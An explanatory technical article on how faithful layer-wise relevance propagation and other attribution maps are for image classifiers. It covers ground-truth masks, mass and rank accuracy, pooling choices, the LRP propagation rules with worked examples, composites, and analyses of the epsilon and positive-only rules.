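# How faithful are relevance maps? Layer-wise relevance propagation and other attribution methods in controlled image tasks

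## What a relevance map says, and what a controlled test can check

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains why a neural network gave a particular output for a particular input. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015. It is an attribution method, meaning that it scores every pixel of an image for its contribution to one output of a trained network. People use these scores to check, for example, whether a network recognises a horse from the animal itself or from something else in the picture. Attribution methods often disagree with one another, so researchers have built tests in which they know, or very nearly know, which pixels should score highly.

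The networks in question are image classifiers, which take the pixel values of an image and compute a class score, or logit, for each class they can recognise. A last step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods normally explain the score before the softmax. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) both define the task that way. The probability of "horse" goes up when the score for "car" goes down, so a map of the probability would mix evidence for a horse with evidence against a car.

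An attribution method gives each pixel a number, its relevance, for a chosen target class, usually the one the network predicted. A positive value is supposed to mean that the pixel counted towards the target class, and a negative value that it counted against it. A relevance map, also called a heatmap or saliency map, shows these numbers as colours. LRP starts from the target score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, so that the relevance of all pixels adds up to the score. The division can follow different rules, which can give quite different maps.

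Six other methods turn up again and again in comparisons with LRP:

- The gradient is the derivative of the target score with respect to each pixel value: how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly.
- Gradient×input multiplies this derivative by the pixel value. A pixel with value zero therefore gets no relevance, whatever the network does with it.
- Integrated gradients averages the derivative over a series of images leading from a baseline, often plain black, to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
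- Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient, but on the way back it throws away negative signals at every ReLU, the unit that passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero.
- Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps are much coarser than the image. It weights each feature map by its average gradient, adds them up, drops what is negative and enlarges the result to image size.
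- Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the target score falls.

All of these methods involve choices. Integrated gradients needs a baseline, occlusion needs something to put over the patch, and LRP needs a propagation rule. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution means something only relative to such choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. With that much disagreement, either some of the maps are wrong or they measure different things.

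### Faithful, well placed, or merely convincing

A relevance map is faithful if it reflects what the network used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets the strict standard that a map should pick out all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Localisation is how much of the relevance falls on an object or region chosen beforehand. A map may also look right to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls this plausibility and points out that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse.

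The best-known example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined a classifier trained on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels such as "horse", "car" and "person". The classifier was an older design based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. On some horse pictures, LRP put most of the relevance on a small watermark in the lower left corner that gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carry such a watermark, and it is distinctive of that class. Cutting the watermark out of horse pictures significantly weakened the evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

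They also tested a deep neural network on the same data. Its map highlighted the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag barely changed its decision. So the two classifiers need different maps for the same photograph. The Fisher-vector map would score very badly against an outline of the horse, even though the cut-and-paste tests support it. A method that highlighted the horse for both classifiers would score better but be wrong about the Fisher-vector classifier.

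Deep networks also learn to respond to watermarks. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, pasted random strings of seven characters into 998 pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes, and compared the class scores of 20 pretrained networks with and without the text. Chinese characters affected the scores for "carton", where earlier researchers had noticed the problem, as well as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, one of the 20 networks, as many as 285 classes were susceptible.

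### Two meanings of ground truth

Localisation would be a good test if we knew which region a network uses, but for photographs we do not. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, notes that we do not know which input features are important to a model. A person can outline the horse in a photograph, but a network may also use the pasture, the fence or the rider. Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and that find a "herd of sheep" in a green hilly landscape with no sheep in it.

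Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, showed how far this can distort a score. They took a network that diagnoses chest X-rays and fine-tuned it in two ways, once to push its Grad-CAM maps into the regions that radiologists had outlined, and once to push them out. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the original and the two altered versions classified about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Grad-CAM's hit rate on the outlined regions was 0.11 for the original, 0.58 for the first altered version and 0.03 for the second, although the attribution method, X-rays and outlines were the same for all three. Because the fine-tuning acted on the maps themselves, the three networks may not rely on different parts of the lung, and the hit rates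 cannot show whether they do.

Ordinary benchmark results have the same ambiguity. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 networks on three image collections with object or disease masks, and found cases where prediction was strong but localisation was near zero. The methods may have misplaced the relevance, or the networks may have used something outside the masks.

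Part of the trouble is that "ground truth" has two meanings, which Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, set apart. It can mean the features that determine the label in the data. It can also mean the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) drew a parallel line in the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*

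Suppose every image of class A contains a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and no other image contains either shape. A network that uses only the square will still classify every image correctly, and a faithful map of it will leave the circle blank, even though the circle also predicts the label. Perfect accuracy therefore does not show what a network learned, which is why *AttributionLab* (2023) calls for designing the network as well as the data.

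A less drastic remedy is to strip the images until only one region carries any information about the label, so that an accurate network almost has to use it. Another is to remove one part of the image and measure the effect. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of a part as *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the part), where *f* is the model's output. This works in synthetic images, where a bird without wings can be a normal picture. In a photograph, something has to fill the gap, and the filling may itself affect the output. The definition also favours occlusion, which computes the same quantity and is certain to pass the test if it removes the same parts in the same way.

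The watermark case looks different once the two meanings are separated. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 pictures of dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They then used five attribution methods, two of them variants of LRP, to map test pictures with and without the watermark. Under every condition, the area where the watermark could appear received about twice the average importance per pixel when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in this measure, while whether it had been informative or evenly spread in training explained at most 3%.

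The maps clearly fail as a test against the data, because a bright watermark in a map does not show that the network learned a shortcut. The evidence on faithfulness is less conclusive. A network trained with the mark on half of all pictures may have to process it, if only to cancel it out of the fur underneath, and then the mark does influence the output. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which makes evidence for "dog" and evidence against it look alike. One of their results is harder to explain away. When they reversed the encoding, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, and retrained the networks, classification was about as good as before. Yet LRP with the epsilon rule now gave the area less importance with the mark than without it, a bigger change than the choice of encoding should cause. The other LRP variant in the study still gave the area more importance with the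 mark.

The Pascal VOC finding holds despite this because Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by cutting and pasting the tag. They used the map to decide where to cut, but the map alone would not have been enough to establish the finding.

### Scoring a map against a mask

When a test supplies a right answer, it is usually a ground-truth mask, the set of pixels that the test counts as the right place for relevance. Arras and colleagues proposed two scores for comparing a map with a mask, both running from 0 to 1. Mass accuracy is the relevance inside the mask divided by the relevance in the whole image. Rank accuracy is the share of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. The older pointing game uses only the most relevant pixel in each map. A map scores a hit if that pixel lies on the object, and the result is the share of hits over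 many images. Objects in photographs tend to be near the centre, so a method that always points there already does well. *Saliency-Bench* (2023) lists the pointing game among the measures of agreement with human understanding, separately from measures of faithfulness.

For example, an image has 100 pixels, 10 of them inside the mask. A map assigns 10 units of relevance in total, 6 of them inside the mask, and 7 of its 10 highest pixels are inside the mask. Its mass accuracy is 6/10 = 0.6 and its rank accuracy is 7/10 = 0.7. The chance level is 0.1 for both scores, because a map with evenly spread relevance would have a tenth of it in the mask, and a random ranking would on average have one of its top ten pixels there.

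The mass accuracy expected by chance depends on the size of the mask, which affects how to read published scores. In the datasets Cedro and Chlebus used, the average mask covers 29.7% of a pet photograph but only 1.4% of an X-ray with a collapsed lung. A mass accuracy of 0.3 would therefore be no better than chance on the pets but about twenty times chance on the X-rays.

The two scores are also sensitive to different faults. In the 100-pixel example, adding 10 units of relevance to one of the three top-ten pixels outside the mask lowers mass accuracy to 6/20 = 0.3 and produces a miss in the pointing game, but rank accuracy stays at 0.7. If the network instead uses only 3 of the 10 masked pixels, and a perfectly faithful map puts all the relevance on those 3, mass accuracy is 1.0. The other seven places in the top ten are then filled from 97 pixels with zero relevance, so rank accuracy averages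 about 0.35 if ties are broken at random. Rank accuracy can therefore penalise a correct map when the mask includes pixels the network doesn't use.

### What happens to colours and minus signs

A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and most attribution methods return a relevance for each. Scoring requires pooling these into one number per pixel, which must be non-negative for mass accuracy. The code that Arras published for the two scores offers six ways to do this, and the choice can change the score, as a toy example shows. Suppose pixel A, the only one in the mask, has channel relevances (4, −3, 0), and pixels B and C, outside the mask, have (1, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0).

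| Pooling | A | B | C | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add channels, take the absolute value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Add channels, set negatives to zero | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Largest absolute value (max-norm) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute values (l1-norm) | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Root of the summed squares (l2-norm) | 5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Sum of squares (squared l2-norm) | 25 | 2 | 5 | 0.78 | 1 |

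Every row uses the same map, but mass accuracy ranges from 0.17, half the chance level for three pixels, to 0.78. Simply adding the channels with their signs would give 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 for the whole image, and mass accuracy, which divides by that total, would be undefined. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this by keeping only positive relevance before computing the score. Squaring gives the strongest pixels more weight, so it raises the score if those pixels lie inside the mask and lowers it if they lie outside.

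Arras and colleagues tried ten poolings and reported, for each method and each score, the one that did best on their benchmark. Variants of the squared l2-norm worked best for mass accuracy and the max-norm for rank accuracy. Reporting the best pooling is fair in that it shows every method at its best, but a user with an ordinary photograph has no mask to help choose a pooling, and scores from papers that pool differently are not comparable.

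Discarding the sign also causes a problem when an image contains more than one object. If the target class is "cat" and the image also contains a dog, negative relevance on the dog may be right, since the dog counts against "cat". Taking absolute values or squares makes that relevance positive, so it is scored as misplaced. Cedro and Chlebus keep the signs separate and score the share of positive relevance inside the mask together with the share of negative relevance outside it. This credits negative relevance on the dog, but it also assumes that nothing on the cat counts against "cat".

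## How layer-wise relevance propagation works, rule by rule

LRP shares out the score of the target class from the output down to the pixels, and a little notation makes the rules for doing so easier to compare. Neuron *j* receives an activation aᵢ from each input neuron *i* through a weight wᵢⱼ, so that input contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The sum of all contributions plus the bias bⱼ, a constant learned in training, is zⱼ. The ReLU then turns zⱼ into the neuron's output. Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron *j*. The procedure has five steps:

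1. Run the image through the network and store every activation.
2. Give the output neuron of the target class its own score as relevance, and every other output neuron zero.
3. Divide the relevance Rⱼ of each neuron among its inputs. The part that goes to input *i* is the message Rᵢ←ⱼ.
4. Add up the messages that arrive at each lower neuron: Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down to the pixels.

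The propagation rule applies at step 3. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. A max-pooling unit, which outputs the largest value in a small patch, passes all its relevance to the neuron that supplied that value. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights. The target class need not be the one the network predicted. A tutorial from TU Berlin, for instance, multiplies the output scores by an indicator of the actual class, which sets the scores of all other classes to zero.

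LRP takes about as long as computing one gradient. The LRP software library Zennit replaces each layer's gradient computation with the chosen rule and then runs an ordinary backward pass, according to its manual, *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*.

### Conservation, and where relevance leaks

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined LRP by constraints and left the formula open. The messages leaving a neuron must add up to its relevance, and the messages arriving at a neuron must add up to its relevance too. It follows that every layer holds the same total:

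*f*(*x*) = … = Σ R (one layer) = Σ R (the layer below) = … = Σ R (pixels)

This property, called conservation, is a weak requirement, because a map whose pixels add up to the score may still be unfaithful. Bach and colleagues themselves gave a counterexample, which divides the score of a linear classifier in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, so nothing in a picture classified as a horse can count against "horse". A map that put the whole score on the top left pixel would also conserve it.

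They also tested the approach on synthetic images with a known answer. A classifier was trained to label image tiles positive if they contained a polygon, whether or not they also contained circles. Pixels near polygons received positive relevance, pixels near circles weakly negative relevance, and empty regions about zero. But the classifier used counts of local image features, and the method combined LRP with a Taylor approximation at the top, so the result is not evidence for any particular rule in a neural network.

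In practice, conservation holds only approximately, partly because of biases. If each input receives the share zᵢⱼ/zⱼ, the messages add up to Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ). For example, a neuron with contributions 5 and −2 and a bias of 1 has zⱼ = 4. Its inputs receive 5/4 and −2/4 of its relevance, or three quarters in total, and the remaining quarter is assigned to the bias. With a negative bias, the inputs together receive more relevance than the neuron had. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's share over the inputs if necessary, and Zennit can set biases to zero during the backward pass. Both remedies restore the total by attributing the bias's effect to the inputs, although none of them contributed it.

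The other common leak is deliberate, and comes from the ε in the epsilon rule.

### Five ways to divide a neuron's relevance

The table gives the share of Rⱼ that each rule assigns to input *i*. The superscripts + and − mean that only positive or only negative values are kept, so zⱼ⁺ is the sum of all positive contributions and zⱼ⁻ the sum of all negative ones, each including the bias if it has that sign. The last column applies each rule to a neuron with no bias and contributions of +6, +2 and −6, so zⱼ = 2.

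| Rule | Share that goes to input *i* | Shares for +6, +2, −6 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | 3, 1, −3 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.5) | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) | 2.4, 0.8, −2.4 |
| Gamma (γ = 0.25) | (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γzⱼ⁺) | 1.88, 0.63, −1.5 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | α·zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β·zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻, with α − β = 1 | 1.5, 0.5, −1 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |

LRP-0 treats positive and negative contributions alike. It divides each contribution by their sum, so the shares can be far larger than 1 when the contributions nearly cancel. If the third contribution were −7.9 instead of −6, zⱼ would be 0.1 and the shares would be 60, 20 and −79. Signs also multiply as relevance passes down through the layers, so an input that inhibits a neuron with negative relevance gets positive relevance, because it suppresses evidence against the class.

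The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ. In the case with zⱼ = 0.1, an ε of 0.5 reduces the shares to 10, 3.3 and −13.2, and the stabiliser absorbs 83% of the neuron's relevance. Neurons whose inputs nearly cancel therefore contribute less to the map, but the ratio of positive to negative shares within each neuron doesn't change. The size of this effect depends on ε. Zennit's example of a standard configuration uses 0.000001, and at that size the epsilon rule is LRP-0 with protection against division by zero. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) points out that using LRP-0 in every layer of a ReLU network gives the same map as gradient×input, and that the epsilon rule gives a very similar one.

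The gamma rule keeps negative contributions but gives positive ones extra weight. Larger values of γ shrink the negative shares. In the example, γ = 1 gives 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6. As γ grows without limit, the unamplified terms become negligible and the gamma rule approaches the positive-only rule. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, warn that the denominator can still come close to zero when γ is small, so the gamma rule only partly fixes the instability of LRP-0.

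The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. It divides α among the positive contributors and −β among the negative ones, however strong or weak either side is. If the −6 in the example were −0.01, LRP-0 would give that input a share of about −0.001, but the alpha-beta rule with β = 1 would still give it −1. The rule therefore identifies which inputs supply negative evidence, but does not preserve how much there is compared with the positive evidence.

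Papers write this rule in two ways. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses the form in the table, with α − β = 1. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two terms and require α + β = 1, so α = 2, β = 1 in the first form is α = 2, β = −1 in the second. The difference is easy to miss, but it affects the relevance of inhibiting inputs, which is positive in Bach and colleagues' own example of α = β = 1/2.

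The positive-only rule ignores inhibition. An input with a contribution of −6 gets nothing, and the other two get shares of 0.75 and 0.25 however strongly the neuron fired. Excitation Backprop, which other researchers developed separately, uses the same rule. Because the shares are never negative and add up to 1 (biases aside), they can be read as probabilities. If a token starts at the target class and moves down one layer at a time, going to each input with a probability equal to its share, the chance that it ends at a given pixel is that pixel's relevance as a fraction of the score. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) extends this idea by recasting gradients and the whole alpha-beta family as a two-player game on the network, in which a relevance map summarises the paths that play can take.

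Rules that separate the signs also need a positive starting score. Suppose the score for "cat" is −2. LRP-0 still works, because the relevance and the denominator are both negative and the signs cancel. The positive-only rule instead passes the −2 down to the neurons that raised the "cat" score, which inverts the signs of the whole map. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note this risk for the alpha-beta rules. It arises most easily for classes that the network did not predict, which are the classes one needs to examine to see whether a map is class-discriminative.

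Bach and colleagues proposed their rules as sensible ways to meet the constraints, and a later theory, deep Taylor decomposition, justifies most of them. It treats a neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant, and approximates that function by its slope at a reference point, a nearby pattern of inputs at which the neuron's activation would be close to zero. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter by Samek, Arras and colleagues, shows how the choice of reference point determines the rule. A reference point at the origin gives LRP-0, a point closer to the actual input gives the epsilon rule, and a search that reduces the positively contributing inputs more than the others gives the gamma rule. The alpha-beta rule has no such derivation except when it reduces to the positive-only rule. Because the multiplier is only approximately constant,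 the theory can justify a rule but doesn't guarantee that the final map is faithful.

### Why the first layer needs its own rule

All five rules start from the contribution aᵢwᵢⱼ, which is zero for a pixel with value zero, even though a dark pixel can be evidence. Bach and colleagues give the example of a handwritten "1", which is a "1" partly because it lacks the horizontal bar that would make it a "7". Lapuschkin and colleagues had the same problem with networks that play Atari games, where the black background has the value zero and would never receive relevance. They used the w² rule at the bottom of the network and the positive-only rule everywhere else. The w² rule ignores the pixel values and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, wᵢⱼ² / Σₕ wₕⱼ².

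For images the more usual choice is the box rule, also written zB. It uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, lᵢ and hᵢ:

share of pixel *i* = (aᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / (the same expression, added up over all pixels that feed neuron *j*)

For a positive weight, the numerator is (aᵢ − lᵢ)wᵢⱼ, so a pixel receives relevance for being brighter than the minimum, lᵢ. For a negative weight, it is (hᵢ − aᵢ)|wᵢⱼ|, so a pixel receives relevance for being darker than the maximum, hᵢ. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a neuron's two inputs are a black pixel (0) with weight −2 and a mid-grey pixel (0.5) with weight +1. LRP-0 assigns all the relevance to the grey pixel. Under the box rule, the numerators are 2 for the black pixel and 0.5 for the grey pixel, so they receive shares of 0.8 and 0.2.

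No share can be negative under the box rule, so a positive share does not necessarily mean that a pixel raised the neuron's activation. A mid-grey pixel with a negative weight lowers the activation, but it receives a positive share because it lowers the activation less than a white pixel would. Any negative relevance in the finished map must come from layers further up.

The flat rule is cruder still. It spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over all its inputs, so it shows which part of the image feeds into the neuron but not what in that part activated it. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, this would erase all information about location.

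### Two objects and three layers

The examples so far cover a single neuron, but the most important differences between the rules build up over several layers. A toy network small enough to compute by hand shows these differences.

In this example, an image contains two objects. Object A has the units a1 and a2, object B has b1 and b2, and all four equal 1. Each layer has two A-neurons, which both compute 3·a1 + 2·b1 − 2·b2, and two B-neurons, which both compute 3·b1 + 2·a1 − 2·a2. Their outputs are the a1, a2, b1 and b2 of the next layer. Since 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, each layer triples the values from the layer below, and the proportions stay the same. At the top, one A-neuron starts with a relevance of 1.

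Only object A has a net effect on this neuron's output. Setting both units of B to zero leaves the output unchanged, while setting both units of A to zero reduces it to zero.

LRP-0 divides the relevance of 1 so that a1 gets 3/3 = 1, b1 gets +2/3 and b2 gets −2/3. The net relevance is 1 for A and zero for B, as it should be. The separate values for b1 and b2 are also correct, because removing b1 alone would cut the neuron's output by two thirds and removing b2 alone would raise it by two thirds. But in a picture they appear as a red and a blue spot on an object with no overall influence. A has only 1/(1 + 2/3) = 60% of the positive relevance and only 1/(1 + 2/3 + 2/3) = 43% of the absolute relevance. Further layers change nothing here, because b1 and b2 compute the same thing and carry opposite relevance, so they cancel exactly.

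The positive-only rule counts contributions of 3 from a1, 2 from b1 and none from b2, so it assigns 60% of the relevance to A and 40% to B. In the next layer down, A-neurons again send 60% of their relevance to A, but B-neurons send 40% of theirs to A, so A's share falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. After a third layer, it is 50.4%. Each step makes it harder to tell where the wandering token began, until the maps for objects A and B are nearly the same. The maps look clean, with no negative spots, but contain almost no information about the target class.

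The gamma rule with γ = 0.25 falls in between. Its contributions are 3.75, 2.5 and −2, so the b1 and b2 entries no longer fully cancel, and about 12% of the net relevance goes to B in the first layer. After three layers, A has about 72%.

| Rule in each of the three layers | Net relevance on A after 1, 2, 3 layers | Share of positive relevance on A after 3 | Share of absolute relevance on A after 3 |
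|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 60% | 43% |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 88%, 79%, 72% | 56% | 47% |
| Positive-only | 60%, 52%, 50.4% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 120%, 148%, 187% | 75% | 47% |
| LRP-0 twice, then positive-only | 100%, 100%, 60% | 60% | 60% |

The choice of pooling can change the ranking of the rules as well as the score of a single fixed map, so the best-scoring rule depends on the column. LRP-0 gets a perfect score when the signed relevance of each object is added up first, and the worst score when absolute values are scored unit by unit.

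The toy network illustrates two mechanisms, noise that cancels and loss of class information, but it can't rank the rules for real networks. Its weights make the contributions of B cancel exactly, which would not happen in a trained network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe how, in real networks, alpha-beta rules applied in every layer tend to highlight the same features whichever class is being explained. In the toy network's alpha-beta row, with α = 2, the contrast between the objects instead grows from layer to layer, until B has a net relevance of −87% despite having no net influence. This could wrongly suggest that alpha-beta rules are especially good at telling classes apart.

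### Composites

The last row of the table mixes two rules, and in this toy example the mixture puts the highest share of absolute relevance on A. Most users of LRP on image classifiers now combine rules in a similar way, and such a combination is called a composite. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a composite that came into use without anyone testing it properly. It applies the epsilon rule (or LRP-0) in the fully connected layers near the output, an alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers below, and the flat or box rule at the input.

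Near the output, there are few layers and the neurons represent whole objects or their parts, so it is useful to keep the negative evidence that distinguishes a cat from a dog. In layers closer to the input, the signed contributions of individual pixels change erratically from one pixel to the next, a problem called gradient shattering that gets worse with depth. The chapter by Samek and colleagues argues that in these layers it is often impractical to identify the positive or negative effect of each pixel, and that it is better to assign relevance to groups of pixels by favouring positive contributions.

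Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate the difference with VGG-16, a 16-layer network, and a picture of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog. With the same rule in every layer, either LRP-0 or the positive-only rule, the maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlight much the same areas, whereas composites separate the two animals. When the researchers extended the flat rule upwards from the input through more of the convolutional layers, the map changed from fine detail, such as the pattern of the cat's fur, to a coarse blob over the whole cat. One picture can't establish that composites are more faithful, but it does show that a description of an LRP map is incomplete unless it gives the rule used in each layer.

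Zennit includes several composites whose names list their rules in order from output to input. EpsilonPlus applies the epsilon rule to fully connected layers and the positive-only rule to convolutions. EpsilonPlusFlat adds the flat rule for the first layer. EpsilonGammaBox uses the gamma rule in the convolutions and the box rule at the input, where the user has to supply the lowest and highest pixel values.

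Researchers do not agree that a composite is always the right choice. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues recommend first trying the positive-only rule in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, since it has no parameter to tune. They say this rule tends to be too unselective on typical image classifiers, but they use it throughout the image part of a visual question-answering network, where earlier measurements had favoured it over a composite. If a task has an objective measure of explanation quality, they suggest searching over rules and parameters for the best combination. That is reasonable when the measure captures faithfulness, which a localisation score on photographs may not.

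### Merging batch normalisation

Before any of this, the network itself usually needs some preparation. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the output of a neighbouring layer so that training runs more smoothly. Once training is over, such a layer only multiplies by a constant and adds another:

output = g·(z − μ)/√(v + δ) + s

Here μ and v are the mean and variance recorded in training, g and s are a learned scale and shift, and δ is a tiny constant. If z comes from a convolution with weights w and bias b, a single convolution with weights w·g/√(v + δ) and bias (b − μ)·g/√(v + δ) + s can replace both layers without changing the network's output for any image.

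Its relevance maps may still differ, because LRP depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) recounts Sundararajan's objection, which was based on two networks that differed only in the arrangement of their ReLUs. They computed the same function but received different LRP attributions. The same problem can occur with two linear layers. Let h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x2, and let the output be h1 − h2, which equals x1. Set both inputs to 1. If the layers are merged into one, any of the five rules gives all relevance to x1, apart from the little that ε absorbs. If the layers are kept separate, the positive-only rule discards h2, passes all relevance to h1 and splits it evenly between x1 and x2, although x2 has no effect on the output. LRP-0 correctly gives all relevance to x1 in both versions, because in the two-layer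 version the negative relevance that x2 receives through h2 cancels the positive relevance it receives through h1.

Merging removes this ambiguity for batch normalisation by fixing one form of the network. If the normalisation directly follows a convolution, it is merged into that convolution. The question-answering network in Samek and colleagues' chapter has a ReLU between the two, so the normalisation constants have to be merged into the layer after the normalisation instead. Zennit merges the layers only while it computes a map, then restores the original network.

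Residual networks have shortcuts that skip some layers and add an earlier activation to a later one. In ordinary code this addition is not a layer, so no rule can be applied to it. Zennit replaces it with an explicit summing layer, whose default rule divides relevance between the shortcut and the main branch in proportion to what each added.

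## Mathematical analysis and weight-randomisation tests

Some faults of a relevance map follow from the propagation rule itself, so analysis can reveal them without a mask. The main complaint against the epsilon rule is that its maps are as noisy as the gradient, and against the positive-only rule, that its maps barely depend on the target class. Proofs support both complaints, but real networks only partly meet the proofs' conditions.

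### The epsilon rule and the gradient

As mentioned earlier, the epsilon rule turns into gradient×input in a ReLU network as ε goes to zero. To see why, follow the relevance per unit of activation, cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ, down through the network:

1. At the output, the relevance is the score itself, so c = 1. The derivative of the score with respect to itself is also 1.
2. If neuron *j* is active, its output aⱼ equals zⱼ, so LRP-0 sends aᵢwᵢⱼRⱼ/zⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼcⱼ to input *i*.
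3. If neuron *j* is inactive, it contributes nothing to the layer above, receives no relevance and passes none on. The derivative of the ReLU is zero there too.
4. Adding up the messages gives Rᵢ = aᵢ·Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ over the active neurons, so cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ. This is the chain rule for the derivative of the score with respect to aᵢ.
5. At the bottom, each pixel's relevance is its value times the derivative of the score with respect to it.

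A positive ε multiplies cⱼ by zⱼ/(zⱼ + ε) at every active neuron. With ε = 0.25 and zⱼ = 10, this factor is 0.976, so a path through 16 such neurons keeps 67% of its weight. With the same ε and zⱼ = 0.25, the path loses half its weight at each neuron. The match with gradient×input is therefore exact only in the limit as ε approaches 0.

Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved more generally that the epsilon rule is ordinary backpropagation with the slope of each nonlinearity replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are the same, either 1 or 0. But a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful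 maps in networks with sigmoid units because the relevance was concentrated on a few features.

The equivalence also requires the same rule in every layer, so it fails if the input layer uses a box rule. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence for networks without biases, but the derivation also holds with biases if zⱼ includes the bias.

The epsilon rule therefore has the same weaknesses as the gradient. The score of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in the pixels, and the gradient is the slope of the piece on which the image lies. Suppose a score rises by 1 as a pixel goes from 0 to 1, with an added zigzag of height 0.1 whose sides have slopes of +10 and −10. Changing the pixel from 1 to 0 lowers the score by about 1, but gradient×input at 1 gives 11 or −9, depending on the side of the zigzag. Deep networks have a great many linear pieces, which leads to the gradient shattering described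 earlier. On an Inception v3 network, Ancona and colleagues saw more variation from pixel to pixel in all the gradient-based maps than in occlusion maps. A gradient-based map correctly describes the effect of tiny changes to the image, but it can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole region.

### Why positive-only maps become alike

Dropping the negative contributions removes this noise, but *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that it also removes most of the difference between the maps for different classes. Under the positive-only rule, each neuron's relevance map is a weighted average, with no negative weights, of the maps of the neurons that feed it. Averages of a set of maps resemble one another more than the original maps do. The maps of different neurons therefore grow more alike higher in the network, until the output neurons for "cat" and "dog"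 have nearly the same map.

The shares in each layer form a non-negative matrix, and passing relevance through several layers multiplies these matrices. Sixt and colleagues proved that the product converges to a rank-one matrix, C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. If v is the relevance at the top, the relevance at the bottom is Cv = c(γᵀv), which is the same pattern c times a single number. Since software rescales maps for display, the upper layers can then change only the sign of the whole map.

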